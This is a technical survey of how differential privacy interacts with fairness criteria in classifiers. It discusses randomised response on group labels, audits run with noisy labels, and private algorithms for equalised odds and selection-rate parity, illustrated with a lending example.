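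At ε = 0.1, the selection gap on Bias in Bios nearly disappeared because the model was close to guessing. Naidu warns against choosing such a strict setting just because it has the smallest selection gap. Inaccurate models can also have large gaps. On Adult, the equalised-odds gap was widest at ε = 0.1, where accuracy was no better than predicting a low income for everyone. Averaging over 50 poor models can hide large gaps in each of them, because different runs may favour different groups or lean towards different answers.

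Evidence for language models is less clear. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares VaultGemma-1B, which Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD at ε = 2, with two non-private Gemma models, one of the same size and another, twice as large, from the same model family. The private model showed less preference for stereotyped sentences over alternatives. That improvement did not reliably carry over when the models classified people from Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset based on written descriptions.

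The classification results also varied strongly with the examples and instructions in the prompt, which makes it hard to attribute a gap to privacy. Tenorio and colleagues balanced their test sets so that every group had a base rate of 0.5. The selection gap is then the average of the TPR and FPR gaps, as in the smile experiment, so these tests leave out the conflict that unequal base rates create. The privacy guarantee covers the text that Google used to train the model, but not applicants' records later included in a prompt, which a lender would need it to cover.

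## Adding noise to people's group labels

DP-SGD protects a person's whole record. If only the group label is sensitive, each applicant can randomise that label instead, and the lender can use the noisy labels to train or audit a classifier. Training with noisy labels usually makes a classifier treat the groups more alike, while auditing with them makes existing gaps look smaller than they are.

### Randomised response

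The standard method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. With two groups, each person reports their true group with probability

π = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the other group otherwise. At ε = 1, π is 0.731, so about 27% of the labels are wrong. Someone in group A is e^ε times as likely to report "A" as someone in group B is, which is exactly the ratio that local differential privacy allows.

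With k groups, each person reports their true group with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) and each of the other groups with probability 1 / (e^ε + k − 1). At ε = 1 with six groups, only 35% of people report their true group.

The guarantee covers only what the reported label reveals. A surname or postcode in the same record may still give the person's group away.

### How noisy labels change a model's decisions

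Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, analyse a simple model that predicts each person's outcome label as the most common one among people in the training data with the same features and group. They train the model on noisy group labels but test it on the true ones.

One of their artificial datasets, recast as 1,000 loan applicants, looks like this:

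| | Strong file | Weak file |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 350, all would repay | 350, all would repay |
| Group B | 150, all would repay | 150, all would default |

A model trained on the true groups accepts everyone except people in group B with weak files. The selection rates are 1 and 0.5, a gap of 0.5.

With noisy labels at ε = 1, the people with weak files who report group B include about 110 defaulters from group B and 94 repayers from group A, so the model still rejects weak files from group B. Once ε falls below about 0.85, repayers outnumber defaulters among those people and the model accepts everyone. The selection gap disappears, the TPR stays at 1 in both groups, and the lender makes 150 bad loans.

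The same reasoning works for any features. Let D_A be the number of repayers minus the number of defaulters in group A with a particular kind of file, and D_B the same for group B. Among people who report group A, the expected difference is

π × D_A + (1 − π) × D_B

and for those who report group B, D_A and D_B swap places. If D_A and D_B have the same sign, the noise changes nothing. If their signs differ, the model keeps its original decisions until e^ε falls below the ratio of the larger difference to the smaller, ignoring signs. It then gives both groups the decision that suits the larger one, which is also what a lender would decide if it had never seen the group labels. Noise therefore moves this model in steps from using group membership to ignoring it. Makhlouf and Arcolezi note that ε = 0 is equivalent to deleting the label.

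For any one kind of file, then, noise can only preserve or remove a difference between the groups. To extend this to overall selection rates, Makhlouf and Arcolezi need two more assumptions. The first is that there are no proxies, so each kind of file is equally common in both groups. The second is that the same group has the higher repayment rate for every kind of file where the rates differ. Under both assumptions, noise can shrink the selection gap towards zero but never reverse it. Without the second, a model might accept only group A for one kind of file and only group B for another, so that the differences cancel, and noise that removed just one of them would open a gap.

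### Proxies can reverse the gap

Most real features are correlated with group membership. In that case, the theorem shows only that the favoured group's lead in selection rate cannot grow. The lead can fall below zero, and in one of their artificial datasets it ends up larger in the opposite direction. Here is that dataset as 1,000 loan applicants, with the number who would repay in brackets:

| | Weak file | Middling file | Strong file |
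|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 270 (30) | 200 (170) | 30 (30) |
| Group B | 30 (0) | 440 (170) | 30 (30) |

A model trained on the true groups accepts middling files from group A but not from group B. For these files, D_A is 140 and D_B is −100, so a model trained on the noisy labels accepts them from both groups when ε is below ln(1.4), or about 0.34. This raises group B's selection rate far more than necessary, because 88% of group B has a middling file.

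| Group labels in training | Selection rate, A / B | TPR, A / B | FPR, A / B | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.46 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.15 | 0.11 / 0 | 230 |
| Noisy, ε below 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 330 |

The selection gap goes from 0.40 in favour of group A to 0.48 in favour of group B. (When Makhlouf and Arcolezi trained models on the data, they measured 0.39 and 0.46.) The TPR gap also reverses, but shrinks from 0.72 to 0.13, while the FPR gap grows from 0.11 to 0.79. An auditor who checked only equal opportunity would report a large improvement. Makhlouf and Arcolezi did not measure FPR, but the FPR gaps can be calculated from the proportions they published.

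Proxies can also produce a selection-rate gap that noise in the group labels cannot change. In a third artificial dataset, the model makes the same decision on the same file for either group, but one group has more good files, so the gap is 0.26. Adding noise at ε = 0.1 left it at 0.26.

### The equal-opportunity theorem

Makhlouf and Arcolezi also state that noise can only shrink the TPR gap towards zero, provided that the true labels are reliable. They call labels reliable when people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in both groups.

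This assumption makes the theorem trivially true for their majority-label model. If 70% of the applicants in each group with a given file would repay, the model accepts that file from both groups, with or without noise. D_A and D_B have the same sign for every kind of file, so the noise changes no decisions and the TPR gap does not change. The gap may not be zero, since the good applicants in one group may have better files.

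At one step, the proof treats the good applicants in each group as having the same mix of files, which does not follow from the stated assumption. The theorem gives a substantive result if that condition replaces the stated assumption and one group's repayment rate is at least as high as the other's for every kind of file. In that case, noise can narrow the TPR gap but cannot reverse it. The dataset that Makhlouf and Arcolezi offer as an example of reliable labels meets the replacement condition but violates the stated assumption. For one kind of file in it, everyone in one group has a positive label, compared with 36% in the other.

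The repaired theorem still covers only equal opportunity. A similar result for FPR would require people with negative labels to have the same mix of files in both groups. In the reversal example, the mixes differ slightly among good applicants but greatly among bad ones, which is why the FPR gap grew so much.

### Results on real data

Makhlouf and Arcolezi then trained random forests, a more flexible kind of classifier, on four real datasets and averaged the results over 100 runs. Noisy race labels reduced the selection gap from 0.21 to 0.15 on COMPAS and from 0.13 to 0.09 on LSAC. With noisy sex labels, the gap fell slightly on Adult and showed no steady trend on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants.

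They attribute the German Credit result to a violation of their second assumption, because women had the higher repayment rate in one category of credit history and men in the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because most people repaid in every combination of sex and credit history, so a model that used only those two facts would accept everyone and have no gap. The proportions they publish for the other three datasets also imply the same decision for everyone. The measured gaps must therefore come partly from other features in the random forests, which makes these experiments a loose test of the theory. A German Credit test set also contains only 200 people.

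The gaps narrowed in different ways. On Adult and LSAC, the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate rose. On COMPAS, the rate for Black defendants stayed the same, and fewer of the other defendants received a favourable prediction. The majority rule may explain the difference. When noise makes a model ignore group membership, the model gives people in both groups the label that is more common among people with similar files. In the versions of the data used here, 82% of people in Adult and 94% in LSAC had the favourable label, but only 24% in COMPAS did.

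*On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2023) had found the same pattern by varying the cut-off for a positive label. Noise mostly raised the disadvantaged group's rates when positives were common, and mostly lowered the advantaged group's rates when positives were rare.

### Noise in several attributes

If proxies reveal the group anyway, a natural next step is to add noise to them too. In the 2023 study's COMPAS experiment, adding noise to race alone reduced the selection gap from 0.23 to 0.15, and adding it to race, sex and age eliminated the gap. The TPR and FPR gaps also shrank, but the differences in accuracy and precision between the groups grew. With noise added to all three features, the number of prior offences was the only accurate feature left, which makes the result less impressive. The model also predicted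 COMPAS's own risk score rather than re-arrest.

One exception that matters for equalised odds was the Adult dataset with the income cut-off at $10,000, where the FPR gap was small without noise and grew when the researchers added it. They warn that noise can create disparity in a model that was fair without it.

People can randomise several attributes separately, dividing the privacy budget among them, or treat each combination of values as a single label. With three yes-or-no attributes and a total ε of 1, the separate method reports all three correctly 20% of the time and the combined method 28% of the time. Makhlouf and colleagues found that the choice mattered only when privacy was weak. On COMPAS at ε = 4, the TPR gap was 0.09 with the separate method and 0.27 with the combined method. On Adult at ε = 8, the combined method had a slightly smaller gap, 0.38 compared with 0.43. They attribute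 the different results on the two datasets to how closely the attributes are related in each.

In a broader study, *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) tested seven local methods, including randomised response, on three datasets with four noisy attributes each. On Adult at ε = 0.25, the selection gap between men and women fell from 0.37 to about 0.34 and the ratio rose from 0.44 to about 0.48, with only about a 1% loss in accuracy and similar measures. These improvements were small, and the ratio remained far below four-fifths. In data on public health insurance in Texas, the accuracy gap between people with and without disabilities widened from 0.17 to 0.30. The fairness measures did not include FPR, so the results don't show whether equalised odds improved.

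Arcolezi and colleagues also proposed giving more of the privacy budget to attributes with more possible values. On Adult, sex has 2 of the 122 values across the four attributes, so it gets a budget of only 0.82 when the total ε is 50. Randomised response then makes about 31% of the sex labels wrong. This probably explains why the gaps on Adult stayed slightly narrower at every total budget they tried.

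### Noise designed to narrow gaps

Randomised response flips group labels with the same probability in both groups, but the probabilities can differ. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, looked for the flipping probabilities that most reduce the difference in base rates between the reported groups at a given privacy level. In their exact solution for two groups, members of the larger group report their group by tossing a fair coin, and members of the smaller group tell the truth with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 0.816 at ε = 1. With more groups, a computer has to search for the best probabilities.

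In the original lending example, the groups are the same size, so either group can toss the coins. The true base-rate gap is 0.30. The gap between the reported groups is 0.139 under randomised response and 0.105 under the optimal method.

A smaller gap in the training data does not guarantee a fairer classifier. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove a link between the two for selection-rate parity, but only for equally accurate classifiers that already have the best possible trade-off between accuracy and parity. The theorem also assumes that the groups' shares of the data stay the same. Their optimal method always changes those shares. In the lending example, the reported groups contain 66% and 34% of applicants instead of half each. The theorem doesn't cover the method, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

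In those experiments, the method nearly halved the selection and TPR gaps between men and women on LSAC when ε was large. Part of this reduction has little to do with privacy, because the method sets one group's labels by coin toss however weak the guarantee, and so discards information that the guarantee would allow it to keep. On a bank marketing dataset, the TPR gap between age groups was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 8.6 under FairBalance, which reweights the training data. The mean of the TPR and FPR gaps was 2.7 points, compared with 2.3 under FairBalance, a difference within the margin of error. The method therefore clearly improved on FairBalance in equal opportunity but not in equalised odds.

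Ghoukasian and Asoodeh conclude that local differential privacy is a beneficial alternative to the central kind, which can harm fairness. However, local noise in these studies protects only a few chosen attributes and leaves the other features and the true labels exact, whereas DP-SGD, a central method, protects the entire record. It would be more informative to compare local noise with a model that never receives the group label, since adding strong noise to that label has nearly the same effect as removing it.

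### How noisy labels hide gaps in an audit

Now suppose the classifier is fixed, and an auditor has accurate decisions and true labels but only noisy group labels at ε = 1. For example, the degraded lending classifier replaces 10% of its predictions in group A and 40% in group B with coin tosses. Its selection gap is 0.111, its TPR gap is 0.09 and its FPR gap is −0.12.

Of the 1,000 applicants in each group, about 731 report their true group and 269 the other one. The reported group A is therefore 73.1% group A, and the reported group B is 26.9% group A. Each reported group's selection rate is an average of the two true rates with those weights, so

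reported gap = (0.731 − 0.269) × true gap = 0.462 × true gap

The TPR gap depends only on the people who would repay, 500 in group A and 200 in group B. Of those reported as group A, 366 are truly in group A and 54 are in group B, so 87.2% are labelled correctly. Of those reported as group B, 146 are truly in group B and 134 are in group A, so nearly half are mislabelled. For the FPR gap, the same calculation starts from 500 defaulters in group A and 800 in group B.

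| | Group A's share of reported A | Group A's share of reported B | Fraction of gap visible | True gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46% | 0.111 | 0.051 |
| TPR | 87.2% | 47.9% | 39% | 0.090 | 0.035 |
| FPR | 63.0% | 18.7% | 44% | −0.120 | −0.053 |

In general, if group A's true share of the people counted is s and its reported share is r, the visible fraction is

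(2π − 1) × s(1 − s) / (r(1 − r))

The visible share of a gap is largest when the two groups contribute equal numbers of people to the count. When groups are the same size but have different base rates, an uncorrected audit therefore hides more of the error-rate gaps than of the selection gap. When the groups differ in size, it can hide more of the selection gap instead. The visible share is smallest when one group is a small minority. If a group makes up 10% of the people counted, fewer than a quarter of those reported as members actually belong to it, and only 19% of the gap is visible.

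Noise also makes the ratio of selection rates look closer to 1 than it is. The original classifier's ratio of 0.53 would appear as 0.75 at ε = 1, and below about ε = 0.77 the lender would seem to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

In *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) prove that a classifier that ignores the reported labels has exact parity between the reported groups exactly when it has exact parity between the true groups. This holds for both selection-rate parity and equalised odds. It follows from the formula, because the visible fraction is above zero whenever ε is.

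If the classifier uses the reported labels, the equivalence fails. Suppose the original lender sees reported selection rates of 0.393 and 0.297, and equalises them by accepting 13.8% of the rejected applicants who reported group B. Some of the extra loans go to people in group A who reported "B", and many people in group B miss out because they reported "A". The true selection rates are 0.470 and 0.317, so a gap of 0.15 remains. Mozannar and colleagues call this an "illusion of non-discrimination".

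### Correcting for a known flipping rate

The auditor knows π, so it can undo the average effect of the noise. For any set of people, such as the good applicants who got loans,

estimated number in group A = [π × (number reporting A) − (1 − π) × (number reporting B)] / (2π − 1)

About 318 good applicants with loans report group A and 203 report group B. The formula turns these into 385 from group A and 136 from group B. For all good applicants, it turns 419 and 281 into 500 and 200. Dividing the first pair of corrected counts by the second gives TPRs of 0.77 and 0.68, the true values. Mozannar and colleagues do the same with a matrix, which also handles more than two groups. The correction uses no additional privacy budget, and publishing π doesn't weaken privacy, because the guarantee holds even against someone who knows how the noise works. But the correction requires the classifier to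 ignore the reported labels, so it would not have revealed the gap of 0.15 in the previous example.

Those counts are averages over many possible sets of noisy labels, and a real auditor has only one set. Dividing by 2π − 1, which is 0.462 at ε = 1, magnifies whatever luck that set contains. For the 2,000 applicants here, the label noise alone gives the corrected gaps these standard errors:

| | True gap | Standard error after correction |
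|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.111 | 0.042 |
| TPR | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| FPR | −0.120 | 0.046 |

The auditor would probably detect the selection and FPR gaps, but could easily miss the TPR gap or get its direction wrong. The TPR estimate is the least precise because it depends on only 200 good applicants in group B. The auditor would need about 30,000 applicants to reduce its standard error to 0.02. At ε = 0.1, all three standard errors are roughly ten times as large, so the same precision requires about a hundred times as many applicants.

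Mozannar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error for equalised odds. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of records but grows with C², where C is e^ε / (e^ε − 1) for two groups. C² is 2.5 at ε = 1 and about 110 at ε = 0.1. The bound also grows with the inverse square of the smallest combination of group and true label. For the lender at ε = 1, the bound is about 38 with 95% confidence, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. The standard errors above are a better guide to the precision of an audit this size.

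*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses randomised response in its audits of race and ethnicity. Only about 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity. The company randomises those answers over six categories, combines them with probabilities estimated from surnames and locations, and encrypts the result before comparing groups. One measure it calls a false-positive rate divides false positives by everyone in the group, instead of by people with a negative true label. The original lender would score 0.05 for group A and 0.08 for group B on this measure, even though its FPR is 0.10 in both.

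Osoba and colleagues considered storing a table of randomised labels but rejected the idea because they did not want a lasting link between members and racial categories, especially one that might be wrong. Their system instead deletes each person's data after every audit. However, if an auditor randomises the same answers again for each audit, every repetition uses more of the privacy budget. After ten audits at ε = 1 with six categories, the most frequent of one person's ten labels would be the true one about 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single label. Reusing a single noisy label would avoid this, but the auditor would have to store it.

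## Enforcing either criterion under a privacy guarantee

An auditor only has to measure a gap, but a lender that wants to close one must also use people's records to adjust its decisions. Under differential privacy, that adjustment can't depend much on any one record. Some theorists have argued that no useful classifier can be both private and fair.

### An impossibility theorem

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argued that differential privacy sometimes rules out exactly equal error rates, even for an algorithm that knows the whole population. They claimed that a private algorithm satisfying equal opportunity can do no better than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the proof. The proof takes a classifier that satisfies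 equal opportunity on one population and constructs a neighbouring population on which the groups' TPRs supposedly differ. Agarwal calculated that both TPRs are 1 on the second population, so the classifier still satisfies equal opportunity. He still thought the claim was true, and proved a stronger version with a different proof.

The new proof assumes that δ is zero. Suppose that private training on the lender's 2,000 records produces some classifier h with probability above zero. Adding or removing one record can shrink that probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can't reach zero. At most 4,000 such changes turn the lender's data into any other set of 2,000 records, so training can produce h from any dataset. If the algorithm must never produce an unfair classifier, h has to be fair on every dataset.

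Only constant classifiers pass that test. If h is not constant, some two applicants get different decisions, and we can always choose such a pair from different groups. If both are in group A, any applicant from group B gets a different decision than one of them. Say h accepts strong files in group A and rejects weak files in group B. Take a dataset where everyone in group A has a strong file, everyone in group B has a weak one, and both groups include people who would repay and people who would default. On this dataset h accepts all of group A and none of group B, so the selection, TPR and FPR gaps are all 1.

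The argument therefore applies to selection-rate parity as well as equalised odds, as Agarwal points out. Allowing small gaps doesn't help, because a gap of 1 exceeds any useful tolerance. More predictive files don't help either, unlike in the example from Pinzón and colleagues, where equal opportunity lowered accuracy because the files predicted repayment badly. The lender's best constant classifier rejects everyone and correctly classifies 65% of applicants, compared with 86.5% for its original classifier.

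But each premise can be questioned. If δ is above zero, a classifier with a probability of δ or less on one dataset can have zero probability on the next, which breaks the chain. Requiring fairness on every dataset is also extreme, since that includes absurd ones like the example above. Agarwal suggests asking whether the result still holds if the algorithm only has to handle more realistic populations.

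The weakest premise is probably that the algorithm must never produce an unfair classifier. At ε = 0.1, after 4,000 steps, the definition guarantees only that a classifier almost certain at the start still has a probability of about e^−400, or roughly 10^−174. That counts as a failure under the theorem, but no lender would worry about it. Cummings and colleagues dropped this premise in the second half of their paper. They proved that a private algorithm can learn an accurate classifier that is approximately fair with high probability, and gave an efficient algorithm for doing so. This result avoids the theorem because it allows the algorithm to fail occasionally, not because it allows a small gap.

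### Why equalised odds needs more data

A lender that accepts a small chance of failure then has to work out how many records it needs. Laplace noise on a count at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 14 people, which changes a rate less when the rate covers more people. The table assumes that the number of people each rate covers is known exactly.

| Rate in group B | People it covers | Error from privacy noise | Ordinary sampling error |
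|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| FPR | 800 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| TPR | 200 | 0.07 | 0.028 |

The same noise causes five times as much error in the TPR as in the selection rate, because only a fifth of group B would repay. To bring the TPR error down to 0.014, the lender would need five times as many applicants from group B. In general the factor is 1/p, where p is the share of positives in the group, so equal opportunity is hardest to enforce privately in groups where positives are rare.

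Enforcing equalised odds requires the counts in all eight cells, four for each group. This doesn't use more of the privacy budget, because adding or removing a person changes only one count. But a lender that publishes noisy cells has to sum two of them to get the number of acceptances, which raises the error in the selection rate to 0.02. If it needs only selection rates, it can get a smaller error by adding noise directly to the number of acceptances.

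With ten times as many applicants, the privacy error in group B's TPR falls tenfold to 0.007, while the sampling error falls only to 0.009. At ε = 0.1, adding noise to central counts gives the TPR gap about the same standard error as randomising group labels did in the audit at ε = 1.

### Two private algorithms for equalised odds

Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, considered a company that holds its customers' financial records but not their race, and a regulator that holds the race data. Earlier researchers had proposed that the two train a fair model together under encryption, so that the company never sees the race data. Jagielski and colleagues objected that the finished model can still leak that data, a risk that differential privacy limits. For example, a support vector machine contains some of its training records, so if race is one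 of the features, anyone with the model can read off those people's race.

Their simpler algorithm, DP-postprocessing, is a private version of the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues:

1. Train an ordinary classifier without using group labels.
2. Count the people in each combination of prediction, group and true label.
3. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count. The scale is 2/ε instead of 1/ε because changing one person's group takes them out of one cell and puts them in another.
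4. Solve the linear program with the noisy counts, allowing slightly larger gaps than the lender's tolerance to make room for the noise.

The guarantee holds with probability 1 − β, for a β that the lender chooses. With two groups and β = 0.05, it requires every combination of group and true label to contain more than about 20/ε people. At ε = 0.1 that is 203 people, and the lender has only 200 good applicants in group B, so the theorem doesn't apply. At ε = 1 it does, and gives these limits:

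| | Most that privacy can add |
|---|---|
| TPR gap | 0.23 |
| FPR gap | 0.085 |
| Share of wrong decisions | 0.12 |

These are worst-case limits. The noise has a standard deviation of about 3 people per cell at ε = 1, which shifts group B's TPR by only about 0.014. But a lender that wanted a proven limit of 0.02 on the extra TPR gap would need about 2,050 good applicants in group B, or 20,500 applicants overall.

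DP-postprocessing avoids Agarwal's theorem because its fairness guarantee can fail with probability β and covers only datasets with enough people in every cell. Agarwal reconciles the theorem with the work of Jagielski and colleagues by noting that they allow δ to be above zero, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DP-postprocessing has δ = 0.

DP-postprocessing also requires each applicant's group membership at the time of the decision, and Jagielski and colleagues note that US law forbids using race in consumer credit scoring. Its accuracy guarantee is relative to the non-private post-processing method, which may be worse than the best fair classifier.

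Their other algorithm, DP-oracle-learner, avoids both limitations by building fairness into the training, which runs as a game between two programs, the Learner and the Auditor. In each round, the Learner picks a classifier at random, with exponentially higher probability for classifiers that have a lower total of errors and fairness penalties. The Auditor measures the classifier's TPR and FPR gaps, adds Laplace noise, and raises the penalty on whichever gaps are too large. The lender then judges each applicant with a classifier drawn at random from all the rounds.

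Raising B, the cap on the penalties, forces the gaps closer to the tolerance but loosens the limit on errors. This trade-off doesn't arise without privacy, because the lender can compensate by running more rounds. Under differential privacy, the lender has to divide its privacy budget among the rounds, so more rounds mean more noise in each.

The limits for DP-oracle-learner also shrink more slowly as the data grows. To halve the part of the fairness limit that comes from noise, a lender needs about twice as many records with DP-postprocessing but four times as many with DP-oracle-learner. Part of the difficulty comes from making decisions without using group membership. Jagielski and colleagues constructed an example with a limit γ on the FPR gap, in which changing one person's recorded group can change the lowest achievable error by order 1/(γm), where m is the number of records. If the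 classifier may use group membership, the change is of order 1/m. With γ = 0.05, the change is about 20 times larger when the classifier can't use group membership, so hiding one person's group takes far more noise.

Jagielski and colleagues tested DP-postprocessing and DP-oracle-learner on predicting which of about 2,000 US communities had high rates of violent crime. DP-postprocessing achieved a good balance of accuracy and fairness at reasonable values of ε, but DP-oracle-learner did not. They estimated that DP-oracle-learner would reach meaningful privacy with about 20,000 records. Their results suggest that a small lender that wants privacy would lose considerable accuracy or fairness if it were banned from using group membership in decisions. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) proposes an algorithm with better guarantees than an earlier private method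 for approximate equalised odds, in some cases needing exponentially less data.

Both algorithms guarantee privacy mainly for the group label. DP-oracle-learner can protect the whole record if it chooses from a finite list of classifiers, but DP-postprocessing starts from a classifier that the company trained on exact incomes and repayment histories.

### Private algorithms for selection-rate parity

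A lender can check selection rates without knowing who repaid. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) therefore trains a private model on labelled records from one set of people, then applies a correction called DP2DP, which adjusts the model's selection rates using unlabelled records from another set.

This suits lending well, because a lender can use the files of everyone who applied, including those it rejected, to enforce selection-rate parity. Say and colleagues note that extending the method to equalised odds would require labels in the correction step too. The lender would then have to rely on its past borrowers again, which would bring back the selective labels problem and the smaller counts.

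For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the correction amounts to moving the groups' thresholds in opposite directions:

threshold for group A = 0.5 + τ / (2 × A's share of applicants)

threshold for group B = 0.5 − τ / (2 × B's share of applicants)

If the groups are equally large and τ is 0.1, applicants in group A need an estimated 60% chance of repaying to be approved, and those in group B need 40%. If group B were only a tenth of the applicants, its threshold would move nine times as far as group A's, because changing a small group's selection rate causes fewer mistakes. The lender has to find only the group shares and τ, whereas to post-process for equalised odds it would have to find four probabilities from eight noisy cells.

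DP2DP adds Gaussian noise to the group shares and then searches for the correction with a version of DP-SGD. The unlabelled records belong to different people from the labelled ones, so the overall ε is the larger of the two steps' values instead of their sum. Say and colleagues prove that the expected selection gap is at most the lender's tolerance plus a term proportional to log N / √N, where N is the number of unlabelled records. For the best non-private methods, that term is proportional to 1/√N, so privacy adds only the logarithmic factor.

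That guarantee holds however bad the scores from the first step are. This is convenient, but it means the method can equalise selection rates even when a model's scores are uninformative for group B. The careless lender that accepted group B at random would still satisfy selection-rate parity.

On artificial data with six possible labels, the private version at ε = 0.46 came close to the non-private one in accuracy and fairness. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute and ε at 0.5 and 1, it made fewer errors than earlier private methods at similar or smaller selection gaps. One of those methods, from Lowy, Gupta and Razaviyayn's *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022), protects only the sensitive attribute. The unlabelled data in the Adult test were a random fifth of the file, so the test doesn't show what happens when the labelled people are unrepresentative, as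 a lender's past borrowers are.

Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, studied the case where several organisations hold records separately, such as hospitals that each hold their own patients' data. Each organisation sends only noisy summaries to a central server. Xue and Yu also developed a simpler method, CDP-Fair, for a single organisation.

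CDP-Fair uses half of the records to estimate each person's chance of a positive label, with noise, and the other half to choose τ. As τ rises, group A's selection rate falls and group B's rises, so the selection gap never increases. The method adds the same random amount to the gap at every τ, so the entire search needs only one draw of noise. It then picks the τ closest to zero at which the noisy gap is within the tolerance.

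For a lender with 1,000 applicants in each group, that draw has a standard deviation of 0.021 at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6. Xue and Yu note that their approach would work for other measures, such as the TPR gap, with minor changes. If the noise for the TPR gap had to hide one person among the 100 good applicants from group B in the second half of the data, its standard deviation would be about 0.11, five times as large.

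They also divide the loss of accuracy into four parts, which come from learning to classify, doing so privately, finding the fair threshold, and finding it privately. The last two are zero if the best classifier is already within the tolerance. The calculation depends on how smoothly repayment varies with the features and how many people are near the threshold. For one plausible setting with ten features, doubling the number of records reduces the loss from classifying privately by only 12%, but the loss from finding the threshold privately by 75%. With enough data, most of the accuracy lost to privacy therefore comes from learning the scores, not from equalising the selection rates.

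Splitting the same data among more organisations increases the error rate, because each organisation adds its own noise. When Xue and Yu divided 7,200 artificial records among one to five servers, the error rate rose with the number of servers. By their formula, using five servers reduces the effective size of the private sample to a fifth.

On Adult and Law School, their classifiers kept the selection gap below the chosen limit but made more errors than non-private fair classifiers, though the difference shrank as ε rose. These tests were not fully private, because they used the true group shares without noise and chose one setting by cross-validation on the training data. The Adult test used only three features (age, type of employer and education), compared with 102 variables in the DP2DP test, so the two methods' error rates aren't directly comparable.

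The table compares the guarantees, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors. Here k is the number of people in the smallest combination of group and true label, q is that combination's share of the data, and m and N both denote the number of records.

| Method | Criterion | What it protects | Uses group in decisions? | Gap beyond the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-postprocessing | Equalised odds | Group label | Yes | 1/(kε) |
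| DP-oracle-learner | Equalised odds | Group label, sometimes the whole record | Not necessarily | 1/B + 1/(q√(mε)) |
| DP2DP | Selection-rate parity | Whole record | Yes | log N / √N |
| CDP-Fair | Selection-rate parity | Whole record | Yes | 1/√N + 1/(Nε) |

DP-postprocessing seems to have the fastest rate partly because Jagielski and colleagues limit the gap in the training data. The two methods for selection-rate parity limit it among new applicants, which adds a sampling error of about 1/√N. CDP-Fair requires smooth distributions of features and a minimum share for each group. DP2DP makes no assumption about the quality of the scores, but it has no comparable guarantee of accuracy.

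### Corrections on private synthetic data

A lender that doesn't want to run a specialised algorithm could instead release a private synthetic table once and let analysts apply standard fairness software to it. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested this approach on Adult, COMPAS, the Utah part of ACS Income, and an artificial dataset with deliberate bias.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi mainly used a synthesizer called AIM. It repeatedly selects small tables of counts, such as income by sex and education, and measures them with noise. It then estimates a full distribution that fits these measurements and draws artificial records from it. They trained three kinds of classifier at 12 values of ε from 0.05 to 20, repeating everything 20 times, and tested them on real people's records. They compared four set-ups: real data, private synthetic data, and each of these with a fairness correction.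 They measured the gaps in selection rate, TPR and accuracy, but not in FPR, so the results cover equal opportunity rather than full equalised odds.

Without a correction, private synthetic data generally lowered accuracy and sometimes widened the gaps. The statistical tests compare corrected private models with uncorrected ones, so they don't show whether privacy alone affected one gap more than the other. Earlier studies that Angelozzi and Arcolezi review reached different conclusions about the effect of privacy alone. One found that most synthesizers made fairness worse, while another found that those based on tables of counts often preserved or improved it.

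The corrections had a clearer effect. The table gives the average change when the researchers added a correction to a private model.

| Gap | Average change | Share of comparisons in which it narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | −0.119 | 73% |
| Selection rate | −0.088 | 74% |
| Accuracy | +0.020 | 40% |

There were about 21,000 comparisons but at most 2,880 uncorrected private models, so the same model served as the baseline for several corrections. The reported confidence intervals, only a few thousandths wide, are therefore probably too narrow. The averages are still large enough to matter, and because the accuracy gap rose, a lender can't assume that narrowing one gap will narrow the others.

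Reweighing, which changes how much each training record counts, mainly reduced the selection gap. In the lending example, good and bad applicants would get weights of 0.7 and 1.3 in group A, and 1.75 and 0.81 in group B. Both groups then have a base rate of 0.35 in the weighted data, which removes the base-rate term from the gap identity for that data. Reweighing does not directly address unequal error rates, which is consistent with the small improvement in the TPR gap.

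Two methods that change decisions after training narrowed both gaps substantially, with a moderate loss of accuracy. Reject option classification reverses some borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method removes only the part of the selection gap that comes from unequal error rates.

The remaining methods were less useful:

- Learning fair representations, which re-encodes the features to hide group membership, often brought both gaps close to zero but greatly reduced accuracy. On COMPAS it sometimes left only one label in the training data, so that training failed.
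- Exponentiated gradient reduction, the non-private ancestor of DP-oracle-learner, preserved accuracy but narrowed the gaps only moderately.
- Grid search, a simpler relative of it, had little effect, and neither did the disparate impact remover, which adjusts the features so that their distributions match across groups.
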